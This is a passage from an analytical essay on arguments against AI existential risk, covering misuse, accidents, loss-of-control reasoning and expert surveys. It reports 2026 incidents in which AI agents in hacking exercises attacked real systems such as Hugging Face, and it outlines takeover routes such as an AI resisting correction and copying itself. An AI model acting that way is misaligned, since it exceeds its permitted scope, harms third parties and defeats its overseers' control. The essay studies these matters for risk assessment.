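They also compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. Many experiments give a model a role, a goal it must achieve at all costs, and a planted opportunity for blackmail. If the model takes it, that may show only that the model can follow a script.

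Some of these objections do not apply to the incidents of 2026. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the OpenAI agents into attacking Hugging Face, and far too many agents were involved for the attack to count as an anecdote. The comparison with actors also has limits when the break-in is real. Other objections still apply. The agents were in an exercise about hacking, so the hacking is unsurprising, and none of Anthropic's instructions stated which systems were off limits. METR's investigators left much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR and Redwood also belong to the fairly small community of safety researchers that Summerfield and colleagues think is prone to seeing what it fears.

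Anthropic made one of these mistakes in July, when it said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic had decided that the model's statements were not enough to support such a firm claim about its beliefs. Its researchers had meanwhile rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weaker evidence should have made more difference.

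As with James's wall, researchers change one thing and see whether the behaviour changes with it, which is more reliable than asking the model or reading its reasoning. The mundane explanation of the 2026 incidents, like that of Nim and his orange, is that training had made these models very persistent in getting a task to count as done. This explanation doesn't involve hatred, ambition or fear of death, but it still gives the models a goal under the behavioural definition, which is persistence towards a result by whatever route is open.

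## Whether AI risk depends on the disputed abilities

Most of the dispute so far has been about whether machines can have tacit skill, originality, goals of their own or some other ability. The argument that AI is safe also assumes that a machine without that ability can't be dangerous, and whether that is true depends on the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which AI might lead to human extinction. In the first, people misuse AI systems or have accidents with them. In the second, the systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Only worries about the second typically assume AGI or superintelligence.

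### Misuse and accidents

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues used a drug-design AI system to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. According to Swoboda and colleagues, some were potentially deadlier than known ones. The system had no body, no experience of being poisoned and no wish to poison anyone. The researchers chose its goal, and people would still have had to make the chemicals.

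Growing a virus or making a nerve agent takes tacit knowledge, in the form of laboratory skill that people mostly learn by doing. If no machine can put that skill into words, a chatbot will be less useful to an untrained terrorist, but it could still help a trained chemist who already has the skill.

Yampolskiy's 2021 paper calls deliberately malevolent AI the strongest argument against scepticism about risk, because nothing seems to stop somebody from designing a dangerous system on purpose. This is too strong, since somebody who tried would still fail if such a system were impossible to build. But the argument does answer Pinker's question about where a harmful goal would come from if engineers didn't put one in by mistake, because somebody might put one in deliberately.

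A machine needs even less ability to cause an accident. A program that sets drug doses can kill patients because it doesn't understand what a dose is. If critics are right that machines never understand anything, that is a reason to be more careful about where to install them.

Some sceptics accept all this and conclude that the real problem is people. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty: AI is dangerous only in combination with human recklessness, ignorance or malice, so society should work on those and needn't spend much on studying machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research groups could each act sensibly, and others could still produce something dangerous by combining their results. A defender could call that frailty too, but if every mistake counts as frailty, the argument no longer helps in choosing precautions. Some precautions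 may even require the research on takeover that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Losing control of a very capable system

The usual argument about loss of control, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, has five steps:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what people want a machine to do.
2. Whatever its goal, a machine will probably develop Omohundro's drives, such as protecting itself and its goal.
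3. A machine that can improve itself may quickly become far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it will resist.
5. By then it will be too capable for them to stop.

None of the steps mentions consciousness or emotion. The machine needs goals only in the behavioural sense of persisting towards a result.

A program doesn't need a body to start causing harm. Yampolskiy says a program with internet access could affect the world through hired help, digital currencies, internet-connected devices and DNA synthesis. For instance, a program with money could pay a courier to collect a parcel, and the courier wouldn't have to know who the customer was. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 didn't need anyone to do a physical task for them.

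Other disputed abilities matter more. To outwit people who are trying to stop it, a machine would have to make new plans, persuade people and cope with unfamiliar situations. If machines couldn't do these things, people would have a much better chance of keeping control.

A body also becomes important if the machine is to manage without people. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in a 2023 essay that a superintelligence would depend on humans for electricity and computer chips, and so would want to preserve them. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many chances to stop before building one. Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, had earlier asked whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off. (He later became more worried, mainly about malicious use.)

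Swoboda and colleagues combine such ideas into the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They don't think it works once a superintelligence exists, because the machine could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, break into weapons systems and leave copies of itself in many places. These replies depend heavily on defining superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion. They are fair against Richards and Schmidt, who assume such a machine for the sake of argument, but they are not evidence that anyone can build one.

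They also don't fully answer the point about dependence, because money and hacking can't keep a chip factory running without workers. A machine that still needed workers would have a reason to keep them alive, though it could threaten or deceive them, and it might kill them by mistake. This protection will weaken as robots get better at physical work.

Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues find this checkpoint more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop. In 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI, but none of the leading laboratories paused.

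The table summarises what each danger requires.

| Disputed ability | Misuse | Accidents | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit skill | useful, but people can supply it | not needed | needed for some plans, though hired people could supply some of it |
| A body | not needed | not needed | needed only to do without people |
| Original ideas | helpful for new weapons | not needed | probably needed |
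| Understanding | not needed | lack of it makes accidents likelier | competence needed, experience not |
| Insight beyond any program (Gödel) | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| Goals of its own | not needed, since the user has one | not needed | needed only in the behavioural sense |

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the case for loss of control uses "intelligence" in two senses. To outdo people at everything, a machine needs general intelligence, which would include the ability to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. But the claim that intelligence can go with any goal makes sense only if "intelligence" means the narrower ability to find means to a given end. Their objection is a good reason to state which abilities the machine is supposed to have. But it doesn't show that a generally intelligent machine would be safe, because a machine could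 examine a harmful goal and still keep it, just as many thoughtful people have done terrible things.

### How much the argument lowers the risk

Suppose someone is 90% sure that X is human-only and 50% sure that danger requires X, and that these two questions are independent. There are four possibilities:

| | Danger requires X | Danger does not require X |
|---|---|---|
| X is human-only | 45% | 45% |
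| Machines can have X | 5% | 5% |

The argument works only in the top left case, so it excludes the danger with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

The other 55% is the probability that the argument gives no protection, not the probability of a disaster. If this person would otherwise put the probability of a disaster at 10%, the argument lowers it to 5.5%. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than "90% sure" suggests.

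Further evidence that X is human-only wouldn't help much. Even if the person became certain of it, the argument would give only a 50% probability that the danger is excluded. To reach 99%, they would have to be about 99.5% sure of each premise. Assuming the premises are independent makes little difference, because with the person's original two estimates the probability must lie between 40% and 50% however the premises are related.

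A sceptic could reply that there are six candidates for X and that only one of the arguments has to work. If each had a 45% chance of excluding the danger, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be

$$1 - 0.55^6 \approx 0.97$$

But the six arguments aren't independent. They all assume that danger requires some humanlike ability, and much of the doubt about that assumption applies to all six at once. In the extreme case, there is a 50% chance that danger requires all six abilities and a 50% chance that it requires none, so the arguments together have at most a 50% chance of excluding the danger. The right figure for a particular person is probably between that limit and the figure for independent arguments, and it will differ for misuse, accidents and loss of control.

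### A tiny chance of an infinite loss

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy try to make such calculations unnecessary. They write that most people who doubt superintelligence still give it a small probability, and that if "even the tiniest probability is multiplied by infinity", the mathematics counts against the sceptics. Yampolskiy's earlier paper had multiplied the small probability by "the infinite value of the Universe".

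This resembles an argument by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, so Pascal thought it rational to bet on God even if his existence was unlikely. The arithmetic is

$$p \times \infty = \infty \quad \text{for every } p > 0$$

A common objection to Pascal's wager is that other gods might exist, and some might punish people for worshipping the wrong one. The AI version has the same problem. Yampolskiy also writes that a safe superintelligence might solve all the other threats to human existence. If so, *not* building one has some small probability of leading to extinction. Both choices then risk an infinite loss, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no definite answer.

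Another objection is that infinity makes every option look equally good. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to work on AI safety has a 50% chance of doing so, and half of infinity is still infinity. The same is true of someone who promises to start after winning the lottery. So the calculation gives no reason to prefer a large safety budget to a tiny one.

The rule would also make people easy to exploit. In a story by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers Pascal an enormous reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always raise the reward until its value, multiplied by the small chance of receiving it, exceeds the value of the wallet.

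It's also doubtful that the loss is infinite. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-trillion chance amounts to less than a hundredth of one death. The first chance would justify a great deal of effort if it reduced the risk, but the second would not. Counting future generations makes the stakes far larger, but how much effort is justified still depends on the probability of extinction and whether anyone can change it.

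Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy seem to know that the argument is weak. They mention Pascal's wager themselves in two footnotes, and in one they call it "not strong enough to be convincing". People who put the risk at several per cent don't need the argument, because ordinary reasoning about insurance is enough.

### Do people who fear AI imagine it as human?

*Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay Rao wrote in the time of GPT-3, turns the charge of human-centred thinking against people who fear AI. Rao says they engage in "hyperanthropomorphic projection", which means attributing "super" versions of human traits, such as intentions or general intelligence, to machines. Rao thinks these words mean little unless the machine has a point of view, so that there is something it is like to be that machine, as there is for a bat. On Rao's account, a child develops a point of view by having a body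 in a world, but a model trained on the internet has only a heap of text and pictures. Rao therefore compares the idea of a superintelligent GPT to the novelist Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of blue.

Rao is right that a program is not on its way to being superintelligent at everything just because it looks many moves ahead in Go. Rao points out that even a printed bus timetable could be said to plan a thousand moves ahead.

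But Rao's conclusion assumes that a special kind of danger requires experience. Rao allows that a thermostat has an "intention" in a harmless, simple sense. The agents of 2026 were far better than a thermostat at getting around obstacles, and describing what they did doesn't require a view on whether they experienced anything.

Rao also accepts that there are "normal" engineering risks, and gives the example of nuclear weapons, which can end the world. So even if AI is a normal technology in this sense, it could still do enormous damage. Rao disagrees with people who fear AI about whether dealing with it requires new ideas.

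Rao thinks robots that learn through their bodies might one day develop a point of view, and that it might then make sense to treat controlling them as a distinct problem, but considers this about as likely as finding out that ghosts are real. A commenter asked whether Rao believes that nobody will ever build such a machine, that it won't want to harm people, or that it won't be able to. The essay doesn't argue separately for any of these.

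Sceptics can project human traits onto machines too. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a writer who expects a superintelligence to remember humans as its parents, and who notes that people don't usually kill their parents. The writer is attributing gratitude to the machine, which is as much a projection as attributing ambition to it.

Yampolskiy argues that an AI would probably think differently from people and so "find surprising ways to cause harm". The agents that turned a software store into a message board are a small example of why this matters, since nobody had guarded against it. But an AI can be hard to predict without being dangerous. Thinking differently may also give it unusual weaknesses, like those of the superhuman Go programs that lost to a trick an amateur could spot. And if machines are so unlike people, AI safety advocates should also be less confident that machines will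 seek power.

### Limits that only slow machines down

A claim that something is impossible in practice can be too strong and still point to a real obstacle. For example, Landgrebe and Smith may be wrong that nobody will ever build AGI but right that building it is harder than companies expect.

To see what a delay is worth, suppose that once machines able to take over exist, there is a 1% chance each year that they do. (The number is invented.) If they arrive in 10 years, the chance of a takeover within the next 50 years is

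$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

If the disputed abilities arrive in 40 years and carry a 1% risk each year after that, the total risk over their first 10 years is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. The delay would give people time to reduce the yearly risk.

A limit on self-improvement can rule out the worst danger even if the limit lies above human level. Yampolskiy disagrees, saying that limits above that level don't matter. A machine slightly better than the best human engineer would be dangerous, particularly if someone ran a million copies of it, but people would have a better chance against it than against the superintelligence in the five-step argument.

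### What experts believe

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers who had published papers on AI. Of these, 51% agreed that AGI "is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The question didn't define AGI. Some of those who disagreed may think AGI is possible but not inevitable, for example because governments might ban it, so the share who think it is impossible is probably well below 24%.

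O'Donovan and colleagues also describe another survey, in which 76% of the 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who responded thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can doubt current approaches and still expect somebody to find a better one. O'Donovan and colleagues collected the answers to their own survey in June and July 2024, before the mathematical proofs and robots of 2026.

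Forecasts of when machines will match people depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it's hard to see how both dates could be right.

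The median respondent in that survey put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at about 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that one participant, Tim van Erven, regretted taking part because the questions didn't say how extinction would happen or what the AI could do. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to find out whether most researchers took the risk seriously. The 5% figure is evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, but it is a poor measure of how large the danger is.

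People who work on AI safety are more worried and expect AGI sooner. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, and a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent loss of human power by 2100. The difference is partly a selection effect, since people who expect neither AGI nor catastrophe rarely choose this work.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at the beliefs behind these differences. The 111 respondents, who included researchers, engineers and graduate students, rated their agreement with statements about AI. In the survey, AGI meant systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

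| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| People can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

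The answers tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that they could turn off a misbehaving system. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophes. The claim that machines can't have goals is therefore associated with views about risk, as one would expect from the argument from X.

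Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, and the correlations are weak. Knowing the term for Omohundro's idea, "instrumental convergence", had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

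The newest of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts about 24 specific risks. It ran in three rounds in late 2025, and the experts saw one another's reasons between rounds. For each risk, experts in that area estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. The average was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, where people use AI as a tool, and about 17% for AI that pursues the wrong goals. With practical, affordable precautions, the averages fell to 12% and 9%.

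A "catastrophe" in these estimates could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses (which a single very bad hurricane can cause) or comparable damage to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters asked about far larger disasters, with hundreds of millions of deaths, gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The high figure for weapons and cyberattacks matters more to the argument from X, because people can do that kind of harm with machines that have no goals of their own.

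### How the claims enter policy debate

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 10% other misuse. One respondent was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about how people deploy much stupider systems. In their March 2026 paper, O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". They have also made this argument to a wider audience in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* According to its subtitle, their survey suggests that researchers are not.

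The survey doesn't support such a broad answer. It asked for people's single greatest worry, which doesn't show how likely they think other risks are, and they may still want protection against those risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence, although half their respondents called AGI inevitable. Answers did vary with beliefs about what machines can become. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or about keeping AI in line with human interests, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

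In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith went further and dismissed talk of humanity's destruction because they think AGI is impossible. O'Donovan and colleagues don't claim that AGI is impossible. Someone can want governments to concentrate on fraud and bias without having any view on what machines will never do.

Whether attention to extinction distracts from present harms is a political question, and Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that it does. In 2024, for example, the governor of California signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. A few examples can't show that no distraction occurs, however. The researchers also aren't neutral, since one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing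 biased material from training data might do little to prevent a takeover.

Other measures are useful against both kinds of danger. Testing a model's ability to break into computers makes sense whether a criminal or the model itself might misuse that ability, so legislators can require such tests without deciding whether a machine can have goals of its own.
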